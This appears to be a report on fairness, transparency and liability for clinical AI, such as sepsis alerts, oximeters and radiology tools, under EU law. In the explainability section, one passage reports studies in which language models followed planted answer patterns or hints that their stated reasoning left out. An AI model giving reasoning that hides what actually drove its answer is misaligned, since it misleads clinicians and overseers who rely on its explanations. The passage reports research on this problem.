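A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate blood oxygen levels. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models that the National Health Service in England had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units with arterial blood samples taken at the same moment. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light, whereas many earlier studies had used ethnicity as a substitute.

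Readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, a difference that matters near a threshold. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings for darker skin, depending on the model, and in 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. The devices also gave fewer false warnings for darker skin, as they would if the warning threshold were set lower for those patients.

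Martin and colleagues did not assess the monitors that the intensive care units used for treatment, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of ward equipment. But Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern with oximeters in US hospitals. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients.

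Sepsis software often uses oxygen saturation, as do paper scores such as the National Early Warning Score, which adds three points for a reading of 91% but only two for 92%. An oximeter that reads too high would therefore affect both the sepsis alert and the paper score that staff use when the software is down. Some definitions of sepsis also use oxygen levels to identify organ failure, so the same wrong reading could lower a patient's score and keep the patient out of the sepsis count. An audit based on those records would then miss the error. The hospital should ask its oximeter supplier for accuracy figures by measured skin tone, and nurses should not be reassured by a normal reading when a patient with dark skin is breathless.

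### An audit of language models

Language models can change their advice based on a patient's identity even when it has no bearing on the case. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic. They presented each case without a social label, then in 31 versions that added details such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The clinical facts stayed the same, so consistent differences in the advice came from the label.

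The researchers collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they suggested mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income. The models thus recommended too much of one kind of care for some groups and too little of another for others, so a test for undertreatment alone would miss part of the problem.

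Vendors have since replaced many of those models, so the hospital should repeat the test on the version it would use. It could take 50 anonymised notes, change only the label and run each version of each note several times. In a 2020 comment, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of identity are as easy to change as a name (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). For example, notes on patients who needed an interpreter may be shorter and vaguer, and changing a label does not test the effect of that difference.

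### Why two fairness measures conflict

Muhammad and colleagues cite a count of 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) describes three common ones. Demographic parity means the software flags the same share of each group. Equal opportunity means equal sensitivity across groups. Equalised odds requires both equal sensitivity and an equal rate of false alerts among people without the disease. A fourth measure, predictive parity, means an alert is equally likely to be correct in each group.

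Suppose an alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, so it satisfies equalised odds. The disease affects 5% of group A and 10% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 50 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 80 |
| False alerts | 95 | 90 |
| All alerts | 135 | 170 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 47% |

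The share differs because the groups start from different odds. Before any alert, the odds of disease are 1 to 19 in group A and 1 to 9 in group B. An alert multiplies the odds by sensitivity divided by the false alert rate, here 80% divided by 10%, or 8. The odds after an alert are 8 to 19 in group A and 8 to 9 in group B. If sensitivity and the false alert rate are the same in both groups, the share can be the same for useful software only when disease rates are also equal or there are no false alerts. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, published proofs of such conflicts between fairness measures in 2016 and 2017.

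The hospital could raise the threshold for group A until 47% of the alerts in that group were correct. Sensitivity might then fall to 60%, with 30 correct alerts and 34 false ones, and the software would miss ten more sick patients. To have 80% sensitivity and 47% correct alerts in both groups, the software would have to give only 45 false alerts in group A. Changing the threshold can't achieve that; the model would have to get better at distinguishing sick from healthy patients in that group.

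For the sepsis alert, equal sensitivity matters most because a missed case does more harm than a needless check. If an alert led directly to something harmful, such as a biopsy or a toxic drug, false alerts would harm the flagged patients, so the share of correct alerts should be similar across groups. For a programme with limited places, patients with the same score should have the same need, a test that the care-management software failed. Demographic parity rarely makes sense when disease rates differ. In the example, it would require the software to flag 35 fewer patients in group B or 35 more in group A, whether or not they were ill.

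Measured sensitivity still depends on the recorded diagnoses, so the review of notes should come before the comparison.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

Testing by age and sex is fairly easy because nearly every record contains both, and neither is a special category of data under the GDPR. Ethnicity is a special category, and testing by it is harder. The care-management software never used race, and Obermeyer's team could find the bias only because hospital records included patients' own descriptions of their race. If the hospital had deleted that field to protect privacy, the researchers could not have measured the bias. The Parkinson's project described earlier ran into the same problem.

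Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure. A provider of the care-management software would have had to state that it was treating cost as a measure of need, and a reviewer could have challenged that assumption.

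The original Article 10 also let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers, such as the hospital, and to AI systems outside the high-risk category. According to the recitals, deployers' actions can also cause bias, and correcting it serves a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for using sensitive data. The permission does not depend on the 2028 start of the high-risk rules for medical devices, so vendors can begin testing now.

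An organisation may use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary, and on these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
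- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Two of these conditions will be awkward in practice. On a plain reading, the hospital is not allowed to send patients' ethnicity to the vendor, so it would have to run the test itself and send only the results, such as a sensitivity of 33% in one group and 24% in another. The deletion rule suits a single correction better than quarterly monitoring, so the hospital may have to extract the data again, and justify doing so, for each test.

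Article 4a does not require the hospital to test for bias, and the data needed for a test may not exist. Many European hospitals do not record ethnicity, and French law tightly restricts its collection. People can also have good reasons for not wanting an institution to hold this information. Where ethnicity data are missing, the hospital can at least compare patients who needed an interpreter with those who did not, since many records already note this.

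Small patient numbers also limit what the hospital can find. If half of its 1,400 sepsis patients a year are over 75, the hospital could use a full year of data to measure the gap in sensitivity between older and younger patients to within about five percentage points either way, which is as wide as the margin it has agreed to accept. With data from the three-month silent run, it could measure the gap only to within about ten points. For a minority with 70 sepsis patients a year, sensitivity would be uncertain by about 11 points. The hospital can therefore detect a large failure with its own data, but needs the vendor's figures from many hospitals to detect a moderate one.

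### Involving patients and staff

The expert group wants people to be consulted about the definition of fairness, and those affected to have a say in the software's design. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies in which clinical staff helped to develop or test such software. In most of them, developers did not explicitly discuss fairness or bias with participants, and only four studies reported that participants raised such concerns directly.

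Most participants were doctors, followed by nurses. They mainly helped to define requirements, choose variables and improve explanations and screens, while developers decided how the model worked. Patients or their representatives took part in only some of the studies, but this is weak evidence about patient involvement in general, because the review covered only studies that included clinical staff. Many publications described the process so briefly that they may have left out some discussions of fairness.

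Rambach and colleagues argue that leaving nurses out affects the data as well as the interface. Nurses notice small changes in behaviour that electronic records often have no field for. Before a patient's temperature rises, a night nurse may see that the patient is quieter than yesterday, but a sepsis model trained on structured records can't learn from that observation.

The invented hospital is buying finished software, so it is too late to influence the design, but its patients and staff can still review the fairness margin and help decide what information patients receive. A table like the one for groups A and B would help the patients' council discuss concrete questions, such as how many extra false alerts are acceptable to find ten more people with sepsis. One team in the review held separate sessions for doctors and nurses so that hierarchy would not silence anyone, and a few studies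 paid participants or gave them protected time. The hospital could do both at low cost.

The oximeter study is a good example of involving patients. A patient advisor helped design it and co-wrote the article, and the team held focus groups to learn how patients and relatives would feel about being invited to a study of skin tone. The hospital should hold similar focus groups before it starts to record ethnicity, because patients who distrust the question may leave it blank, and if many do, the bias test will be unreliable.

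## Checking what is disclosed and explained

The hospital can test the sepsis alert on its own patients, but only the vendor knows which records the model was trained on and how well it works for groups too small to test in one hospital. The Guidelines cover this under transparency, which has three parts. Traceability means keeping records of the data, the model and each output, so that someone can later trace how the model produced a score. Explainability means being able to give people reasons for an output in terms they understand, and to say why the organisation uses the system. Communication means telling people that AI is involved, what it can do and where it fails.

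A product can do well on one part and badly on another. A chatbot may introduce itself as an AI and give fluent reasons for a diagnosis, yet keep no record of which version of the model gave the answer. The people involved also need different things:

| | Traceability | Explainability | Communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse or doctor | Time and source of each value behind a score | Which values raised the score | What an alert means, and what the lack of one does not mean |
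| Patient or relative | The score and who saw it, if something goes wrong | Why the doctor acted, in plain words | That the software is in use, and its limits |
| Hospital buyer | Origin of the training data; version history | What the model predicts, and from what | Accuracy elsewhere, by patient group |
| Regulator | Technical file and logs | Evidence that explanations match the model | Whether the advertising matches the certificate |

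### What vendors have to disclose

From August 2028, AI medical devices must come with instructions that meet Article 13 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the amended text, the instructions must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the hospital can expect and how the vendor measured it, circumstances that could change that accuracy, foreseeable risks, changes the vendor has already planned, and how to read the logs. If a model needs a blood count to give a reliable score, the vendor would have to say so.

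Article 13 is less strict about some information the hospital badly needs. Vendors must report performance for particular patient groups, and information about the training data, only "when appropriate", which is open to dispute. The article also doesn't require software to explain individual scores. Hospitals must be able to interpret the output and use it properly, but a score with a good manual might be enough for that.

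Staff also have to find the information. In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) showed 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers a 12-heading table of contents based on Article 13 and asked where they would look for the answers to 24 questions. For human oversight, 71% chose the same heading. For 16 of the questions, about half of the respondents or fewer chose the most popular heading.

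Health professionals ranked the question of which patient types were underrepresented in testing second of the 24, while managers ranked it tenth. This is weak evidence that the people who usually sign the contract give the question lower priority, because each respondent saw only two questions, leaving about ten health professionals and 20 managers per question. The managers also did not necessarily work in hospitals. The invented hospital can run a more useful test before it buys anything by asking a night nurse to find five answers in the vendor's manual.

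Patients get much less from the Act. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers only Annex III systems and decisions that significantly affect the person. An alert that also ranked emergency patients could fall under it, but the ward alert does not. The Commission makes a similar distinction in its examples for the Annex III rule on access to public services, which covers software that decides who is eligible but not software that only identifies people who need preventive care.

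As AlgoSoc explains, Article 86 also does not apply where the GDPR provides a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU strengthened that right in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. However, this right covers only automated decisions, and a doctor decides on sepsis treatment. A patient whom the alert missed can ask for the medical record, but probably has no right under either law to an explanation of the score.

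The public can also consult EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. Registration became compulsory in May 2026, and products already on sale had until late November. An entry can confirm a device's manufacturer, class and certificate, but it is much less useful for judging quality. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) describes the register as still unfilled and short of detail on what products do and how their makers tested them. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so the vendor of a class IIb sepsis alert doesn't have to write one.

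### Fourteen radiology products, 55 questions

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) measured how much vendors disclose voluntarily. They examined all 14 class IIb radiology products that an independent Dutch catalogue listed as available in Europe in January 2023, including software for finding breast cancer, tuberculosis and lung nodules. The sepsis alert is also in class IIb.

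The team wrote 55 questions about intended use, development, ethics, validation and caveats, 15 of them from ALTAI. They searched each vendor's website for up to ten minutes and also used the catalogue, EUDAMED and open-access papers with a co-author from the vendor. One researcher gave each answer one point for full information, half a point for partial information and zero for none. A product's score is its total as a percentage of 55.

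Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, or 16 points out of 55. Vara, which identifies normal mammograms in breast screening, scored highest. SenseCare Lung Pro, which looks for lung nodules and pneumonia, scored lowest, with 3.5 points. Most of the difference came from whether a product had published research, since the four products without a paper scored at most 11.8% and the other ten scored at least 22.7%.

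| Information | Products with at least some of it |
| --- | --- |
| What goes into the model and what comes out | 14 of 14 |
| Accuracy results | 10 |
| Comparison with human experts | 8 |
| Results by demographic group | 5 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Whether patients consented to the use of their data | 4 |
| Compliance with the GDPR | 3 |
| Possible harm from wrong results | 1 |
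| How the vendor monitors for bias | 0 |

The information a hospital needs to judge whether a product suits its own patients was among the scarcest. Vendors disclosed nothing about the training data for half of the products, and gave demographic or clinical details of the patients in it for only three. No vendor had analysed how uncertain its software's predictions were. EUDAMED listed only four of the 14 products and had no fields for algorithms or training data.

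A low score doesn't show that the product is poor, because vendors may have told their customers and notified bodies far more than they published. Fehr and colleagues did not check whether the published information was true. They reasonably defend the ten-minute limit by arguing that a real reader would hardly search for hours, but using a single scorer is a weakness. Every question counts the same, so a vendor could offset missing results on older patients by summarising its algorithm.

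A zero is also ambiguous, because the vendor may have kept a result secret or may never have had one. An earlier pilot suggests that both happen. Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, asked the makers of three tools to complete a similar survey and then questioned them in a call. The tools still scored only 59%, 67% and 67%. Business secrecy explained some of the gaps. But one company had bought some of its training data from a broker and did not know when the data had been collected, and another did not know whether the patients in its open dataset had consented. The hospital should ask such questions before it signs, because a vendor can't disclose information it doesn't have, even if the contract requires it.

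### Later audits

Nobody seems to have repeated the 55-question audit, but later reviews of other products have found similar gaps. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (2024) found 26 products in Europe for analysing tissue slides, and fewer than half had a peer-reviewed paper on their clinical validation. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025), on software for brain haemorrhage, found that vendors' websites often lacked performance figures. Some vendors also advertised bleed-volume measurement, which their certificates did not cover.

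The lung screening review recommends a public database like the one in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it clears. Many of these summaries contain little information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 95.5% of devices had no demographic description of the study patients. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that fewer than a fifth of the summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. A database improves disclosure only if the law specifies what vendors must enter, which Fehr and colleagues also call for.

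### How software explains a score

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) reviews the common methods of explanation. Feature attribution divides a score among its input values, heat maps mark the important parts of an image, and counterfactuals describe what would have to change to alter the output.

Suppose the sepsis alert sounds for an 81-year-old woman. The average patient has a 7% risk of sepsis, which is odds of 7 to 93, and a feature-attribution list shows how her values change those odds:

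| Her value | Effect on the odds |
| --- | --- |
| Lactate 3.8 mmol/l | × 3.0 |
| Heart rate 118 | × 2.0 |
| Temperature 38.6 °C | × 1.6 |
| Age 81 | × 1.4 |
| Systolic blood pressure 128 | × 0.8 |
| Normal white cell count | × 0.7 |

Together these multiply the odds by about 7.5, giving odds of 53 to 93, or a risk of 36%. If the model is a logistic regression, the software can calculate each effect directly from the formula. The patient's lactate is 2.2 units above an average of 1.6. At a weight of 0.5 per unit, this adds 1.1 to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by 3.

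Epic's second version, a tree model, has no single weight for each value. SHAP, the usual method for explaining such models, adds the values one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose a fever alone raises the risk by 2 percentage points, a fast heart rate alone by 4, and both together by 14. Fever adds 2 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with 6. Heart rate gets 8. These credits add up to the correct total, but they don't show that the model treats the combination as much more dangerous than either sign alone.

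A nurse can still use the list to check the inputs. If the woman had an epileptic seizure an hour ago, the seizure could explain the high lactate. But the list can't show whether multiplying the odds by three makes medical sense. It also doesn't help patients whose sepsis the software misses.

A neural network that reads X-rays produces coarse grids, each marking where in the image it found some pattern. Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps, measures how strongly each grid affects the score for a finding such as pneumonia, adds the grids up in those proportions and lays the result over the X-ray in colour. One grid cell may cover several centimetres of chest. The doctor learns roughly where the network found something but has to guess what it was.

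The maps can also be wrong. Adriel Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays, and all of them located abnormalities less well than radiologists. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some methods still produced almost the same maps, so those maps could not have depended on what the network had learned. Six of the 14 products in the radiology audit explained their outputs to users, but only one vendor had published a check of whether the explanations pointed to the right place.

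### Does clinical software have to give reasons?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods cannot give doctors reliable reasons for a single prediction. A doctor who sees a coloured patch over the right lung tends to assume that the software relied on the same signs a doctor would have looked for there. Ghassemi and her colleagues preferred thorough validation on many kinds of patients. Alex John London made a related argument in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked.

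In 2020, Julia Amann and colleagues replied that doing without explanations threatens core values of medical ethics, including the patient's ability to make an informed choice. The aspirin comparison also has a weakness, because a tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a sepsis score depends on blood results that may be late, mislabelled or misleading for a particular patient. A doctor who knows which values most affected the score can check them. In the Romanian survey by Mihut and colleagues, respondents strongly supported not trusting systems whose outputs nobody can verify.

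In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read directly, because an explanation of an opaque model only approximates it. Her advice is good where a readable model is accurate enough, but readability does not guarantee good performance. The first Epic model, a logistic regression, was about as readable as learned models get and still performed poorly.

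In the 2023 experiment described earlier, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on 457 US hospital clinicians. The deliberately biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, for example, or heart failure whenever the patient was obese. Its heat maps should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted bones or soft tissue, which are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

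| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73.0% |
| --- | --- |
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss. That could easily be chance, although the study could not rule out a gain of up to seven points. The study used written cases in an online survey, and most participants were not used to reading heat maps, but most ward doctors are not either. The result counts heavily against using this kind of explanation as a safeguard.

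Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their judgment. In the study of 24 intensive care clinicians using a tool that recommends sepsis treatments, explanations generally raised confidence in the tool, but clinicians varied widely in how often they followed its recommendations. Some adopted one part of a recommendation and rejected another, which is closer to how colleagues discuss a case than accepting or rejecting the whole recommendation.

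Explanations in words have done better in at least one experiment. In the radiology study of April 2026, a language model's list of possible diagnoses had little effect, but its step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without the model. This result is plausible because a radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the image.

The reasoning a language model gives is a poor record of how it reached its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, the stated reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted hint in only 25% of the cases in which the model had used one. Newer models may give more complete explanations, but a hospital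 can't assume so, and doctors should treat a model's reasons as arguments to check.

Explanations have worked better when developers and reviewers use them to inspect a whole model. Researchers discovered the problem with the model that rated asthma patients as low-risk because they could read one version of it as a set of rules. Heat maps helped show that the pneumonia networks were using a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray. A contribution list for the first Epic model would show antibiotic orders raising the score, which would alert a reviewer to the label leakage.

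Patients also have an interest in contesting decisions, and Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that to do so they need four kinds of information: how the system uses their data, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the staff. None of these is a list of how heavily the system weighted each blood value. The most useful items come from validation and the hospital's procedures, so the two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to.

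The hospital should decide whether to buy the sepsis alert software based on its validation. A contribution list is worth having on the screen because it helps nurses spot a wrong or misleading input, but it should not count as evidence that the alert is right.

### What to demand from the seller

The hospital should attach the answers to the contract:

- the version on offer, its certificate and its intended purpose, and confirmation that the brochure promises nothing beyond them
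- what the model predicts, and which definition of sepsis it learned from
- where and when the training records came from, how many patients they cover, which groups are scarce and on what legal basis the vendor used them
- every input the model reads, with a mark beside those that reflect staff's own suspicion, such as antibiotic orders
- sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at other hospitals, for this version, with each stay counted once and predictions made after treatment began left out
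- the same figures by age, sex and, where available, ethnicity, with the number of patients in each group
- circumstances in which the software is known to fail or give no score
- the method behind any explanation on the screen, and a test showing that it reflects the model
- the score, inputs, time and software version for every patient, in a format the hospital can read without the vendor
- new figures before any change to the model reaches the wards

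For each gap in what it discloses, the vendor should state in writing whether it doesn't know the answer, has not tested for it or is withholding the information. If it is withholding information, a confidentiality agreement can deal with that. If it has never tested its alert on patients over 75, it needs to do the test.

### What to tell patients

The duty to inform patients under Article 26 of the AI Act covers only Annex III systems, according to the European Commission text, so telling patients about a ward alert is voluntary under the Act. The separate transparency duties in Article 50, which the European Commission says have applied since August 2026, include making clear to people that they are talking to an AI system. That requirement would cover a chatbot that answers patients' questions, but not the sepsis alert, which does not communicate with patients.

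Hospitals should tell patients when they use decision support software, because patients can't object to software they have never heard of. Admission papers are already long, and hospitals don't tell patients which analyser measures their potassium, but the GDPR requires hospitals to tell patients how they use their data anyway. Mihut and colleagues found that telling patients was among the safeguards that 84% to 91% of their respondents supported. There is also a medical reason to tell them, since a relative who believes that software is monitoring the patient for sepsis may hesitate to call a nurse.

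The notice should therefore be honest about the misses. Something like this would fit on a card beside the bed, in large print and in the languages the patients speak:

> This hospital uses a computer program that looks for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It reads your blood results and other measurements and alerts a nurse if your risk seems high. Most alerts are false alarms, and the program misses about two in three patients with sepsis. Nurses therefore check every patient every four hours, and a doctor decides about treatment. If you feel worse, or a visitor is worried about you, tell a nurse straight away, even if there has been no alert. You can ask us how the program uses your data, and you can object to its use.

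If an alert leads to treatment, the doctor should give the patient the medical reason, such as a fever with a high lactate, and mention that the software prompted the concern. A patient can't discuss the decision if the only reason given is that the computer flagged them.

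## Assigning responsibility and weighing effects on society and the environment

Patients who read the card beside the bed will know that the software misses most cases of sepsis. If a missed case harms one of them, somebody has to find out why, report the harm and compensate the patient. The Guidelines cover these duties under accountability, which includes auditability, the reporting of harm, documented trade-offs and redress.

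The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks in its self-assessment list whether suppliers, users and workers have a way to report weaknesses, and it wants protection for whistle-blowers and trade unions that raise concerns. A nurse who thinks an alert is failing on her ward should be able to report it without going through the manager who bought the system.

### A missed case and its records

Suppose that in late 2028 the hospital uses an alert whose vendor must meet the AI Act's high-risk rules. On Monday the vendor installs an update that stops the software from reading lactate results from one of the laboratory's analysers. On Thursday evening a 78-year-old man recovering from a hip operation has a high lactate. The software treats the value as missing and gives him a score of 4, below the 6 needed for an alert. The night nurse is covering two wards and skips the two o'clock sepsis check. At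 six she finds him confused, with low blood pressure. He gets antibiotics at seven and dies three days later.

Both the software and the routine check failed, and the hospital and the vendor each hold part of the evidence. The hospital has the laboratory result, the times of the checks and, if its contract provides for this, the score with its inputs and software version. The vendor has the code, the tests of the update and the technical file, which it must keep for ten years after the system goes on the market.

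The AI Act, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it does not list the fields that medical software must log. A log showing only that the software calculated a score at 22:05 might comply without showing that the lactate was missing. The six-month minimum storage period is also too short, because the family may have three years or more to sue. The hospital should keep the alert's log for as long as it keeps the patient's medical record.

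### Who reports the death, and who investigates

The MDR and the AI Act divide the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the vendor | Hospital, immediately | AI Act, Article 26 |
| Tell the authorities | Hospital | AI Act, Article 26; in some countries, including Germany, also device law |
| Report the death as a device incident | Vendor, within ten days of learning of it | MDR, Article 87 |
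| Find the technical cause | Vendor, with the device authority assessing the result | MDR, Article 89 |
| Find out why nobody did the two o'clock check | Hospital | National rules and its own procedures |

The AI Act has similar deadlines for vendors, but for medical devices it requires them to report only breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The vendor would therefore report this death only under the MDR. It might also have to report under the AI Act if the alert had systematically missed patients of one ethnic group. The hospital's duty under Article 26 has no such limit, so the hospital should plan to report serious incidents under both laws.

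The vendor investigates its own product, which is a weakness. It must not alter the software in a way that could affect later findings until it has informed the authorities, but it has the technical ability to repair a fault remotely overnight. The contract should therefore require an archived copy of every version that has run on the wards. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand the training and test data. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed.

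An ordinary miss is harder to classify. Suppose the update had worked and the man's score was low because the model is poor. Under the MDR, an incident is mainly a malfunction, a deterioration in performance or inadequate information from the manufacturer. A vendor that declared a sensitivity of 33% can argue that one more miss is none of these. The hospital has 938 such patients a year, so quarterly sensitivity is a better basis for a report. If it falls below the agreed limit, the hospital has evidence that performance has deteriorated.

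### The rights assessment under Article 27

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies only to uses listed in Annex III. The assessment must describe how, when and how often the organisation will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and the arrangements for human oversight. It must also set out what the organisation will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain.

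The organisation sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. Since the July 2026 amendment, the organisation can refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it.

The ward alert doesn't need this assessment, but the hospital should write one anyway. It has already prepared most of the content, and to complete the section on complaints it would have to name the person who will meet the man's family.

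### Suing the vendor

The family can sue the vendor under product liability law without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU had to correct, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes. The 1985 directive still governs older products. The new directive's recitals, included in the version that went for signature, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers and cover software that runs in the cloud. If an update or continued learning changes a product substantially, the modified product counts as newly supplied.

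Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many were making little progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Where no national law exists, patients generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

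The family has to prove that the software was defective, that the man suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, like the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals, courts also consider whether it failed to do so. The faulty update makes the family's case fairly strong. Without the update, the vendor would argue that nobody can expect a model with a declared sensitivity of 33% to catch every patient. The family could reply that a warning in the manual cannot make an unsafe product safe, which is also the position in the recitals. Courts will have to decide how poor a declared accuracy can be before the product is defective.

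Under the directive, once the family has made its claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the vendor to present technical material in an understandable form. If the family sues only the vendor, its access to the hospital's records depends on national law, because the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties.

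Courts must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals include software that lacks a log required by law.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proof would be excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning and innovative medical devices as reasons proof may be difficult. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

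The claim may still fail on causation. Suppose that of 100 patients like this man, 30 die when treatment starts at seven and 24 when it starts at two. Earlier treatment would have prevented only six of the 30 deaths, or one in five, so the vendor could argue that the man would probably have died anyway. Some countries, including France, compensate for the lost chance of survival, but others require proof that earlier treatment would probably have saved the patient.

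The vendor can't reduce what it owes the family by pointing to the skipped check, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. Its contract with the hospital can't limit the family's rights either. Vendors can often escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale, but not when their own update caused it. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

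### Suing the hospital or a doctor

The directive does not cover medical services, so a claim over the skipped check depends on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. Some countries make fault easier to prove. In Germany, courts presume that staff omitted a required step if the medical record doesn't show it.

A hospital becomes a manufacturer under the directive if it develops an alert for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a vendor's product without the vendor's consent and puts it into service. Public funding does not exempt it, because the recitals cover products made for publicly funded services. Hospitals that build their own software are therefore liable even without fault, in addition to having the duties described earlier.

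The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had influenced the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That month the Socialist lawmaker Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

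Kokalari's argument does not help the man's family. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority, which can impose fines, but it gives them no right to compensation. EU law therefore helps the family with evidence against the vendor but not against the hospital.

### Blame for errors that clinicians could not detect

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Tom Lawton and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in 2024, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. A doctor who signs off on a recommendation becomes responsible for it, even with no influence over the model and no practical way to check it. Vendors encourage this by stating in their manuals that clinicians must always use their own judgement.

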